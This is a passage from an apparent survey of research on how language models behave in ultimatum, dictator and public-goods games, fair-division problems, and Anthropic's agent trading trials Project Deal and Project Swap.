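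An altruistic offer of less than the whole sum doesn't fit inequity aversion, because an inequity-averse proposer never offers more than half. It doesn't fit a fixed w above 1 either, because a proposer with that w gives everything away.

A model's average offer can also be far from the offers it usually makes. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44 percent overall, close to the human average. But Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with 10 dollars at stake, it offered about 92 percent when it played for itself against another AI and about 20 percent when it advised a person. A developer who tried only one of these prompts would conclude that the model was either extremely generous or rather stingy.

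Some of this generosity may be a misunderstanding. The prompt gives the model 10 dollars "to distribute" between two players, but the answer form has one field for the amount to keep and another for the amount to "distribute". An answer of 10 in the second field may only refer to the total to be divided. Araujo and Uhlig argue that the large offers are not errors, because the models' explanations often described them as the safest way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for instance, advised a person to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to an AI responder. Araujo and Uhlig suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers and may end up rewarding politeness too much. The experiment can't confirm this, since it doesn't compare any model before and after that training.

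Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much money the models gave up by comparing each proposer's expected payoff with the most it could have earned. This comparison depends on what the responder would accept, so they used the model's own average minimum acceptable offer for AI responders and assumed a threshold of 25 percent for people. By this measure, GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, gave up about 8 percent of the possible payoff against another AI and about 60 percent against a person.

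The figure for people depends heavily on the assumed threshold. An offer of 20 percent counts as certain to be rejected, although many people would accept it. An even split counts as a loss of a third, because the proposer keeps 50 percent instead of the 75 it could supposedly have kept. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models like these may be poorly suited to some economic tasks. That conclusion makes sense if the model's job is to earn as much as possible for the proposer, but a user who wanted a fair deal would not count an even split as a loss.

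### Offers with and without a veto

A generous ultimatum offer may be an attempt to avoid rejection, so it helps to compare it with what the same model gives when the other player can't refuse. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games. They ran each prompt 150 times, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and told the models to answer as if they were human. The instructions came from a 2011 experiment in Northeast India and advised proposers that the smallest possible offer would earn them the most if the responder cared only about money. With that advice, people in the experiment offered 19 percent on average, about half the usual figure.

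| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more than it gives as a dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except with the largest sum |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People in the 2011 experiment | 19% | Played only the ultimatum game |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
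| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

A proposer who fears rejection should offer at least as much as it would give as a dictator. Five of the models gave more as dictators, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to distinguish the two games. The prompts may be part of the reason. The ultimatum prompt includes an argument that a responder who wants money should accept any offer above zero, and a model that believes this has no reason to fear rejection. That could explain why a model would give the same amount in both games, but not why these five gave more as dictators.

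Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave even more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of rejection can't be the only reason for their generous offers there. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, almost always gave nothing as a dictator. Its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee, though it often offered more.

The models also responded differently from people to the amount of money. People in the 2011 experiment offered smaller shares of larger sums, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro did so consistently, and its offers were tiny to begin with. When the prompt mentioned that the model already had 493 rupees, nine of the ten models tended to offer less, whereas earlier earnings had no significant effect on people's offers.

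### Language models in social dilemmas

Early research on language models in dilemmas used systems from the GPT-4 era. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had such models play repeated games against other models, human-like strategies and people. The models behaved differently in the prisoner's dilemma than in coordination games, where players must match their choices. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies also found that behaviour depends on the game and the opponent.

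Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for complete strategies instead of single moves. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. The researchers requested selfish strategies in some prompts and collective ones in others, using several synonyms for each. They then tested the code written for a four-player public goods game against every possible history of the other players' moves over seven rounds.

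| Model | Cooperation with a collective prompt | Cooperation with a selfish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

Changing one word in the instructions thus shifted cooperation by as much as 60 percentage points. Since users can choose that word, Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of others whose assistants earned more. They scored the outcomes from 0 for the lowest possible total payoff to 100 percent for the highest. When the assistants played the public goods game in groups of 4, the final score was 65 percent, and 40 percent of users gave collective instructions. In groups of 64, the score was 4 percent, and 11 percent of users gave collective instructions. The score in the forest game fell from 91 to 15 percent.

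The public goods game also becomes a harsher dilemma as the group grows, because the multiplier stays at 2. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. For inequity-averse agents, the β needed for full contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.97. The collapse therefore doesn't show that group size alone makes the models less cooperative. When the total is fixed, greedy instructions could spread by imitation without lowering it.

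**A network with a fixed capacity.** Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a game that combines a fixed-sum split with a dilemma. Agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each gets capacity in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If all the capacity is worth 2 to either of two agents, an agent that bids x against a bid of y earns

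2x/(x + y) − x.

In the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. An agent that raises its bid to 0.5 while the other stays at 0.1 earns about 1.17 and leaves the other with 0.23. If only these two bids are allowed, the payoffs are T = 1.17, R = 0.9, P = 0.5 and S = 0.23, and they meet all four conditions for a social dilemma.

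The bidding game is a social dilemma only if we leave out the network operator, who receives the bids. When the agents bid high, they earn a total of 1 and the operator gets 1. When they bid low, they earn 1.8 and the operator gets 0.2. The three payoffs add up to 2 in both cases, so when the agents cooperate by bidding low, they take a larger share of a fixed sum and leave the operator with less. Whether this is desirable depends on whose payoffs the designer counts.

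Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round approached the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over several rounds, without further guidance, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. They cooperated when a longer prompt was used, in which they were told that lower bids would benefit everyone and that they should signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The experiment shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy described in the prompt, but it is weak evidence that the model would find the strategy itself.

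Yao and colleagues also had agents play a Cournot game, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. Two agents gradually cut their production from the equilibrium level of 5 units each to 3.75, the level that maximises their joint profit. The researchers described this by fitting a weight on the other agent's payoff. The weight, which plays the same role as w, rose from 0 to 1 over five rounds. It fell to 0 when the other agent broke the pattern and again in the final round, when an agent maximised only its own profit. This cooperation looks strategic, because a lasting concern for the other agent would not disappear just because the game was about to end.

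The agents also behaved erratically when they saw only the sum of everyone's actions, although that sum was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. When one agent valued the good much more than the other, both switched abruptly to selfish play.

### Does a model that cooperates also split evenly?

Few studies give the same model both kinds of game and compare its choices. Araujo and Uhlig tested only splits, as did Polachek and colleagues, while Willis and colleagues tested only dilemmas. We can't simply combine their results, because the studies used different models and prompts.

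*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In it, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B faced fifteen sets of one-off choices, some about dividing money with another player and some about environmental causes. They also played three social dilemmas: a public goods game, a game in which players must contribute enough to avoid a possible loss, and a game with a shared stock. Their partner was a simple program, and the prompt explained its rule.

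For each model, the researchers estimated one utility function from the one-off choices and one from each dilemma. Leaving out a term for the environment, the function is

U = m[(1 − a)x + ay] − e|x − y|,

where x is the model's payoff and y is its partner's. The weight on money is m, and a is the part of that weight that goes to the partner's payoff. The last term penalises inequality if e is positive and rewards it if e is negative. Setting e to 0 gives the same choices as w = a/(1 − a), so an a of one-half means that the model values both payoffs equally.

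A model can also make mistakes. The researchers therefore estimated how reliably each model chose what it valued most, using the formula

P(action) = exp(k · value of that action) / Σ exp(k · value of each action).

The higher k is, the more often the model picks the best action. For example, if it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2.75, it cooperates 56 percent of the time with k = 1 and 92 percent with k = 10. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but someone who ignored mistakes might think they differed. The full model also allows for random slips, a habit of repeating the last move, and a failure to plan ahead.

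Without any instructions about what to value, all three models had an a of about one-half in the one-off choices but close to 0 in every dilemma. The difference was clearest in the public goods game, where Muse and Qwen earned a lot and left little for their partner. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

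No single value of w fits both results. An a of one-half corresponds to w = 1, and an agent with w = 1 contributes to any public good that raises the total. These models therefore cooperated less in the dilemmas than one would expect from their one-off choices.

Even the more generous estimate doesn't predict an even split, because the weight on inequality was close to 0 in both settings. Without a dislike of inequality, an agent with w = 1 is indifferent among all splits of a fixed total. If these estimates are right, the models' one-off choices depended on the size of the total but not on how equal the shares were.

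Behaviour carried over better from one dilemma to another. For language models with assigned personalities, a statistical model of preferences and mistakes fitted in one dilemma usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the language model followed its instructions perfectly. These instructions worked in both settings. Models told to value only their own payoff had an average a of about 0.05 in the games and 0.01 in the one-off choices, while those told to value only their partner's payoff averaged about 0.93 and 0.96. A designer who wants the same priorities in splits and dilemmas may therefore do better to state them than to rely on the model's defaults.

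The study is a limited test of fixed-sum fairness. Some of the one-off choices changed the total as well as how it was divided. The researchers tried only one wording of each game, and the partners were scripted programs that behaved predictably. They also acknowledge that their method can't guarantee only one way to separate preferences from mistakes.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares about a dozen models with people in both kinds of game. Only one of twelve models matched the average human offer of 40 percent in the ultimatum game, and none matched what people give in the dictator game. In most studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time. Every model, including the one that matched human ultimatum offers, either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated.

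People usually contribute less to a public good as the rounds go on, but only one of eleven models did. Seven ended up contributing more than at the start, and three ended up contributing exactly as much. A simple program that contributes when others do reproduced the human decline, with its contributions falling from 48 percent of its endowment to 7 percent.

Evidence also suggests that generosity in splits and cooperation in dilemmas partly share a cause inside a model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it works out an answer. The researchers derived the vector from the dictator game and applied it to other games as well. Adding it increased dictator gifts, public goods contributions and investments in the trust game, and reversing it reduced them.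 In the trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the endowment with the vector and fell to 2.8 percent with its reverse.

This shows that one intervention can change both kinds of behaviour in the same direction. It doesn't show that, without steering, models that give more than others also cooperate more. A model could tend to be generous overall and still respond strongly to details that differ between the games.

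A better test would use several dilemmas with different temptations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, an exploited cooperator gets 0, and the temptation (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator) is 4, 5, 6 or 7. Against a player known to cooperate, an inequity-averse agent cooperates if its β is at least 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.57, respectively. A model that cooperates at 5 but defects at 6 should therefore keep everything in a dictator game, while one that still cooperates at 7 should split equally. Researchers could check these predictions by having the model divide a fixed sum. At a temptation of 7, however, a model might also defect to maximize the combined payoff, which is 7 if one player defects and 6 if both cooperate.

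### What the answers can show about a model

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model accepts a suggested share. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models how many tokens to take from a shared resource, with a number already filled in. One such number was 26, which is above both the best amount for the group (about 11.5 per player) and the selfish equilibrium (about 18.4). GPT-5.4's probability of choosing 26 was 27 percent when the prompt called the number "pre-selected" and said the model could change it, and 88 percent when the prompt called it "pre-filled" and said the model could keep it or choose another. Qwen 3.5 9B's probability was 90 percent with the "pre-filled" wording and 0 when the prompt said to select whatever number it preferred.

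A utility function fitted to one of these prompts would partly reflect the model's response to the sentence about the default. Sensitivity to the default also varied between games. GPT-5.4 often followed the suggested number when taking from a resource but rarely when contributing to a public good, while Llama 3.3 showed roughly the opposite pattern. The researchers didn't test fixed-sum splits, but Polachek and colleagues saw a similar problem in that setting. Their ultimatum prompt already told the models to respond as humans, yet repeating this instruction near the end raised most models' offers.

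**Memorised experiments.** In one example from Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it remembered studies in which people rejected low offers, and that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 percent. An offer based on such knowledge is little evidence of whether the model itself prefers a fair split. It may just be a sensible prediction of what the responder will accept, and a human economist might reason the same way. Araujo and Uhlig concluded from their models' explanations that copying published results played little or no role. The explanations are weak support for this, because a model can repeat a familiar answer without mentioning its source. Researchers could reduce the problem by using unfamiliar rules and payoffs for which there is no well-known human result.

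Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it reached an offer. Many of their models' explanations still mentioned fairness after the models had stopped proposing equal splits. Some recommended "tit-for-tat" in a one-round game. Others described a very generous split as a Nash equilibrium, which Araujo and Uhlig count as a mistake, although such a split can be an equilibrium if the responder would reject anything less. To find out whether a model cares about equality, it is safer to change the payoffs and watch its choices than to ask for its reasons.

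Polachek and colleagues' prompt promised payment in cash, but the models received none. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates Forsythe's 1994 experiment for language models, notes that the original human dictators gave more when the money was hypothetical. A model may therefore look more generous when compared with paid people than with unpaid people. Offering a model 10,000 dollars instead of 10 changes only a number in the prompt, so any effect must come from what the model has learned about such numbers. An agent that controls a real budget might behave differently, especially if it is instructed to protect that budget.

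Results can also go out of date quickly as new models replace old ones. With the same prompts, the average offer rose from 2 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 38 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 23 percent with GPT-4 to 45 percent with GPT-5.1. Two comparisons don't establish a trend, though, and GPT-5 mini offered only 7.5 percent in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. A company that replaces the model behind its bargaining agent can therefore change the agent's offers without changing the instructions.

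## Language models dividing goods among others

A model's offer in the ultimatum game can reflect its idea of fairness, its own interest or a guess about what the responder will refuse. Researchers can rule out the last two by asking the model to divide goods among other people. The model then gets nothing and nobody can reject its decision, so its choice should show which standard of fairness it applies, if it can work out which allocation meets that standard.

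Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models' answers with people's on ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. Each problem lists how much each person values each good and asks for the fairest allocation. Goods can't be divided, but the model may throw some away. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

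### One problem with four fair answers

Hosseini and Khanna also wrote a problem in which each standard selects a different allocation. Person 1 values good X at 45, Y at 20 and Z at 35. Person 2 values X at 35, Y at 40 and Z at 25.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Value to each | Total | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | X | 35, 35 | 70 | Equal value |
| X | Y | 45, 40 | 85 | Envy-freeness |
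| X | Y and Z | 45, 65 | 110 | Best for the worst-off |
| X and Z | Y | 80, 40 | 120 | Largest total |

The equal allocation throws Y away. Both people would be better off if person 1 had X, person 2 had Y and nobody had Z. Neither would envy the other, since person 1 prefers X to Y and person 2 prefers Y to X. Adding Z to person 2's share raises the lower of the two people's values from 40 to 45, but person 1 then envies person 2, because Y and Z together are worth 55 to person 1. Adding Z to person 1's share gives the largest total value, since each good goes to whoever values it most, but person 2 then gets half as much value as person 1.

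### What models and people chose

The next table shows how often answers to the ten questionnaire problems met each standard. One answer can meet several standards, so the rows don't add up to 100 percent. In two of the ten problems, the respondent is also a recipient.

| | Most equal | Envy-free | Best for the worst-off | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 44% | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 41% | 33% | 24% |
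| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 51% | 24% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 39% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 26% | 14% | 36% |

People and models differ most over equality. In one problem with three recipients, 33 percent of people chose an allocation worth 45 to each, although another would have given all three more (48, 60 and 52). GPT-4o chose the equal allocation once in 100 answers, and the other models never did.

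The envy-free column is harder to interpret because most problems have several envy-free allocations (28 in one problem) but only one equal allocation. A model that chose carelessly would therefore pick an envy-free allocation more often than an equal one.

The models' choices also depended on the word "fair" in the prompt. In the problems without money, all four models mostly chose the allocation with the largest total when Hosseini and Khanna asked instead for the "most desirable" allocation or for "an allocation".

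### Choosing an equal allocation and finding one

A model might fail to choose the equal allocation because it prefers another one or because it can't find it. Hosseini and Khanna tested this by listing four or five allocations and asking which was fairest. The list showed who got what but not what each share was worth, so the models still had to look up the values. In the problem where everyone could get 45, GPT-4o and Claude now chose the equal allocation more than 80 percent of the time. Across the five problems tested, Gemini chose the equal allocation in less than 2 percent of answers and Llama in less than 1 percent. Gemini most often chose the allocation with the largest total.

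The first set of answers was therefore a poor guide to the standard GPT-4o and Claude apply. The models' responses to direct instructions also support this. In the problem with goods X, Y and Z, the researchers told the models to find the allocation that both people value equally. GPT-4o found it in 16 percent of answers, Claude in 12 percent, and Gemini and Llama in 1 percent each. When told to find the largest total, the models succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of answers. The total is easier to maximise because a model can take the goods one at a time and give each to whoever values it most, whereas equalising the values requires comparing whole allocations. The models' explanations show that they usually worked through the goods one by one.

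The order in which the prompt listed the goods also affected the answers, though it has no bearing on fairness. In a version with a fixed answer format, Gemini gave the same allocation to one problem 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after the researchers shuffled the goods.

Answers also changed when a model became one of the recipients, though not always in its favour. In one case, Gemini's most common allocation gave itself 97, compared with the 52 it had given the recipient in that position when it was an outsider. In another, Claude gave itself 40 instead of 60. The prompt for this version also said that the allocation would take effect only if everyone agreed, so the risk of rejection could again have affected the answers. The changes therefore can't be attributed to self-interest or modesty alone.

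### Larger problems

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of problems, typically with 5 people and 15 goods. The models had to hand out every good and return only the allocation, without reasoning.

Complete envy-freeness is often impossible under these rules, so the researchers used a weaker standard called *envy-freeness up to one good*, or EF1. It allows one person to envy another if removing one good from the other's share would end the envy. In the problem above, the allocation with the largest total gives X and Z to person 1 and Y to person 2. Person 2 values Y at 40 and envies person 1, but would value person 1's share at only 25 without X, so the allocation meets EF1. An allocation that falls short gets a partial score, such as 50 percent when someone values their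 own share at 20 and another person's share at 40 even without its best good.

| | EF1 score | Share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Rule that maximises the product of values | 100% | 86% |

When told only to be fair, the models came 6 to 8 percentage points closer to the largest possible total value than the product rule did, but they scored far lower on EF1. The gap widened when the researchers made some people value every good more highly than others did. At the most extreme setting, one person's values might average 10 per good and another's 90, so the total is largest when the second person gets nearly everything. As these differences grew, the models' EF1 scores fell quickly while their totals stayed high. Higher values may only reflect a different scale, and a model that favors a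 higher total rewards people who exaggerate their values.

When there were as many goods as people, the models tended to give each person one good, even when this somewhat reduced the total. Their EF1 scores dropped steeply when the number of goods for 5 people rose from 5 to 10. They also did better on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that computes fair divisions, than on comparable artificial ones. So how strongly the models favour the total depends on the kind of problem, and it may also depend on how much they can reason before answering. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark in which models allocate resources over a long series of decisions, reports that shorter limits on their output made models favour the total more, while threats or temptations in the prompt made their allocations fairer.

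**How the prompt presents the values.** Cookson and colleagues normally gave one line per person, listing that person's value for every good, but in another version they gave one line per good, listing everyone's value for it. Claude and Gemini achieved higher totals with one line per good, perhaps because it was easier to see who valued each good most. The researchers report in their introduction that this version made both models slightly fairer, but in their detailed results they report that it made both less fair. Describing the goods as a dead parent's heirlooms or a company's machines made little difference.

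Telling the models to meet EF1 raised their scores, but the scores still fell as people's values became more unequal. When the researchers described EF1 as a purely mathematical task, without mentioning fairness or goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini held steady, but Claude still favoured the total. Designers who already know which standard to apply may therefore get better results by stating the formula than by asking for fairness.

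### Judging one's own share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, but again gave them a share of the goods. Four pirates split ten items. The model plays one of the pirates, and each item is worth 1 to 50 dollars to it. In some prompts the model judges whether its share is acceptable, and in others it chooses whether to keep the share or swap with another pirate. Each model answered the same questions as 150 people, who answered ten each. An answer counts as accepting the share if the model or person calls it acceptable or declines to swap.

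| What the share satisfies | People | DeepSeek-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | 81% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| At least a quarter of the total value | 66% | 58% | 48% | 47% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 42% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| EF1 | 39% | 34% | 5% | 4% |

(The *maximin share* is the most a pirate could be sure of by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst one.)

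Models and people rank these standards in much the same order, but most models accept far fewer shares than people do when the shares meet only the weaker standards. The seven main models gave the same answer as the matched person 55 to 67 percent of the time. Phi-4, a small model, matched people most closely, and GPT-5.6 Terra reached 61 percent.

People made 48 percent of the swaps that would help both pirates, while the models made 80 to 85 percent. People also made 17 percent of the swaps that would help only the other pirate, but six of the seven models made none. GPT-5.6 Terra made 99 percent of the swaps that would help only itself, compared with 72 percent for people and 35 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

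A model may refuse here just to get more, so a refusal doesn't prove that it has a strict standard of fairness. The model also loses nothing by refusing, unlike a player who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game. Han and colleagues examined the reasoning of three models and found that the question largely determined which criterion the models applied. Models that saw only their own share usually checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. Models deciding whether to swap mostly considered their own gain, unless the allocation was envy-free. The researchers recommend further tests with impartial observers.

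### Problems with a fixed total

Every split of a fixed sum has the same total, so the tendency that Cookson and colleagues found doesn't predict how a model would divide 10 units of computing time between two programs. We have to study problems with a fixed total separately to learn that.

Their study doesn't allow this, because people value the goods differently, so the total value depends on who gets what. In the Spliddit data, each person's values add up to 1,000, but that doesn't fix the total. In the problem with X, Y and Z, each person's values add up to 100, yet the total value of handing out all three goods can be anything from 80 to 120. The total is fixed only if everyone agrees on the value of each good.

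Hosseini and Khanna's problems with money come closer to splitting a fixed resource. In one, three people share three goods and 5 units of money, and each unit is worth 1 to anyone. One way of giving each person a good leaves them with values of 45, 40 and 45. Dividing the money is then a fixed-sum split, because the total value is 135 whoever gets it. If person 2 gets all 5 units, everyone is equal at 45. Giving them to person 3 instead makes the allocation envy-free, because person 3 values person 1's good at 50 and would otherwise prefer it to their own.

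| | Money to person 2 (equal) | Money to person 3 (envy-free) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% |

A different allocation reaches a total of 140, but it gives person 1 at most the money. The models chose an allocation with the largest total in only 6 to 16 percent of answers. Most answers from GPT-4o, Claude and Llama were Pareto efficient but not equal, envy-free or highest in total, so they show no clear standard.

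In another problem, two people both value one good at 60 and the other at 40, and there are 50 units of money to divide. Every full allocation has a total value of 150. If each person gets one good, giving 15 units to the person with the better good and 35 to the other leaves both with 75. This split is equal and envy-free, and it is also the best one for the worst-off person. Every model except GPT-4o ignored the difference between the goods and split the money 25/25, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65.

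Hosseini and Khanna count that 25/25 split as maximising the total, because any split that hands out all the money does so once the goods are with the people who value them most. Their finding that models mostly use money to maximise welfare is therefore weak evidence that models prefer a higher total. They acknowledge that there are more ways to meet this standard than the others.

The results of Han and colleagues call for the same caution. When two people place the same value on each item, no swap can help both, so the models' tendency to accept mutually beneficial swaps isn't evidence about how they handle fixed-sum splits. Their tendency to accept swaps that help only themselves might carry over to such splits, but the study doesn't test this.

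*Outraged AI* (2025) uses a fixed total of 30 units, though its models punish splits instead of making them. Both models and people could pay to punish a split. The models punished a 16/14 split much more than a 15/15 split, but their punishment hardly increased as the split widened to 20/10. People's punishment rose more gradually. A model could therefore favour a larger total when the total varies and still object strongly to a small inequality when the total is fixed. The study can't show that any one model does both, because it tested GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models, none of which is a main model in the two studies of impartial division. Its models also had to pay to punish, whereas an impartial divider gives up nothing.

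A fixed total also makes it harder to tell fairness standards apart, because nearly all of them lead to an even split between people who value a resource alike and have equal claims. To see which standard a model applies, researchers would have to give the recipients unequal claims. In the earlier example of reservations for 100 and 50 units on a machine with only 100 available, equal awards, proportional shares and equal losses give three different splits. None of the three main studies includes such a case.

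## Trials of agents in markets and shared systems

In the studies above, the prompt gave the language models the total and the payoffs. An agent trading for a user usually knows only what its own user wants, and it must find a partner before there is anything to divide.

### The price of a used bicycle

A sale creates a surplus whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Suppose a seller would accept 30 dollars for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 90. At a price of 65 dollars, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 25. At 38 dollars, the seller gains 8 and the buyer gains 52. The gains add up to 60 at any price from 30 to 90, so haggling over the price is fixed-sum bargaining.

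Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this kind of bargaining with real belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the experiment in December 2025 with 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting their users.

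Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the less powerful Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that the employees later exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it. They answered a survey before learning which run was real. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total.

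| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price a seller gets for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price a buyer pays for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per user | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher (not significant) |

The two price effects are 12 to 13 percent of the average price of $20.05. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The $27 difference is a transfer from the buyer to the seller, whatever their price limits were.

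Raw averages exaggerate Opus's advantage. Opus sold at an average price of $24.18 to Haiku and $18.63 to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so much of it may come from the pairs trading different items. Anthropic also warns that the agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have gained partly by finding better opportunities.

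The participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got in the Opus run and 11 preferred what they got in the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. This makes sense if they judged each price against their own limit. A buyer who would pay $90 for a bicycle may be happy to get it for either $38 or $65.

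The agents could hardly have aimed for equal gains, because they didn't know each other's limits. In the bicycle deal, the Opus seller asked for about 75 dollars, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they met halfway at 65. Their concessions were equal, but with the limits of 30 and 90 assumed above, equal gains would require a price of 60. If the seller had opened at 95, the halfway point would have been 75.

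Instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it paid $0.56 more, which is not statistically significant. The p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, so the experiment was too small to rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers as much as Opus did.

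An agent also needs information about what an item is worth to its user, or the trade may create no surplus to divide. One agent in Project Deal bought its user the same snowboard he already owned.

### Trading books

Information about users mattered even more in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After the employees had a short chat about what they liked to read, their Claude agents pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor.

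The stock of books was fixed, but trade could still make people better off. Suppose Ana has a novel, Ben a biography and Chloe a cookbook. Each rates their favorite of the three books 3, their own 2 and the other 1. If Ana's favorite is the biography, Ben's the cookbook and Chloe's the novel, a three-way trade raises the total rating from 6 to 9. No swap between just two of them would make both better off.

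To test how well the agents understood their users, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent choosing between two of these books would therefore pick the one its user liked less 39 percent of the time. If every choice mattered equally, the agent's ranking would bring only 22 percent of the gain possible with perfect information, because each wrong choice would cancel out a right one.

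Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. Longer interviews with users could therefore benefit everyone, while better haggling over a price benefits one side at the other's expense.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both trials used Claude models and Anthropic's own employees, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

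### Value created and value claimed

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, so only their instructions differed. Every agent negotiated with every other. The preprint reports about 120,000 negotiations, while GlobeNewswire (2026) reports over 180,000 for the version published in the journal *PNAS*.

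In one scenario, the agents negotiated only the price of a chair. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, involved several issues, so each side could concede what mattered less to it. The value *created* is the total gain of both sides, and the value *claimed* is one side's share. Splitting every issue evenly can reduce the value created. In the earlier example, A and B create 15 if A takes the processor and B takes the memory. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 5, so they create only 10, a third less.

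The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals in all scenarios. In the negotiations with several issues, they also created more value and earned more for themselves. But in the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and did not create significantly more value. Dominant agents earned more in those deals but created less value.

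Warmth seems to help mainly by preventing negotiations from breaking down. Suppose an agent closes 90 percent of its deals and keeps 4.5 out of a surplus of 10 in each. It averages 4.05 per negotiation, while an agent that keeps 6 but closes only 60 percent averages 3.6.

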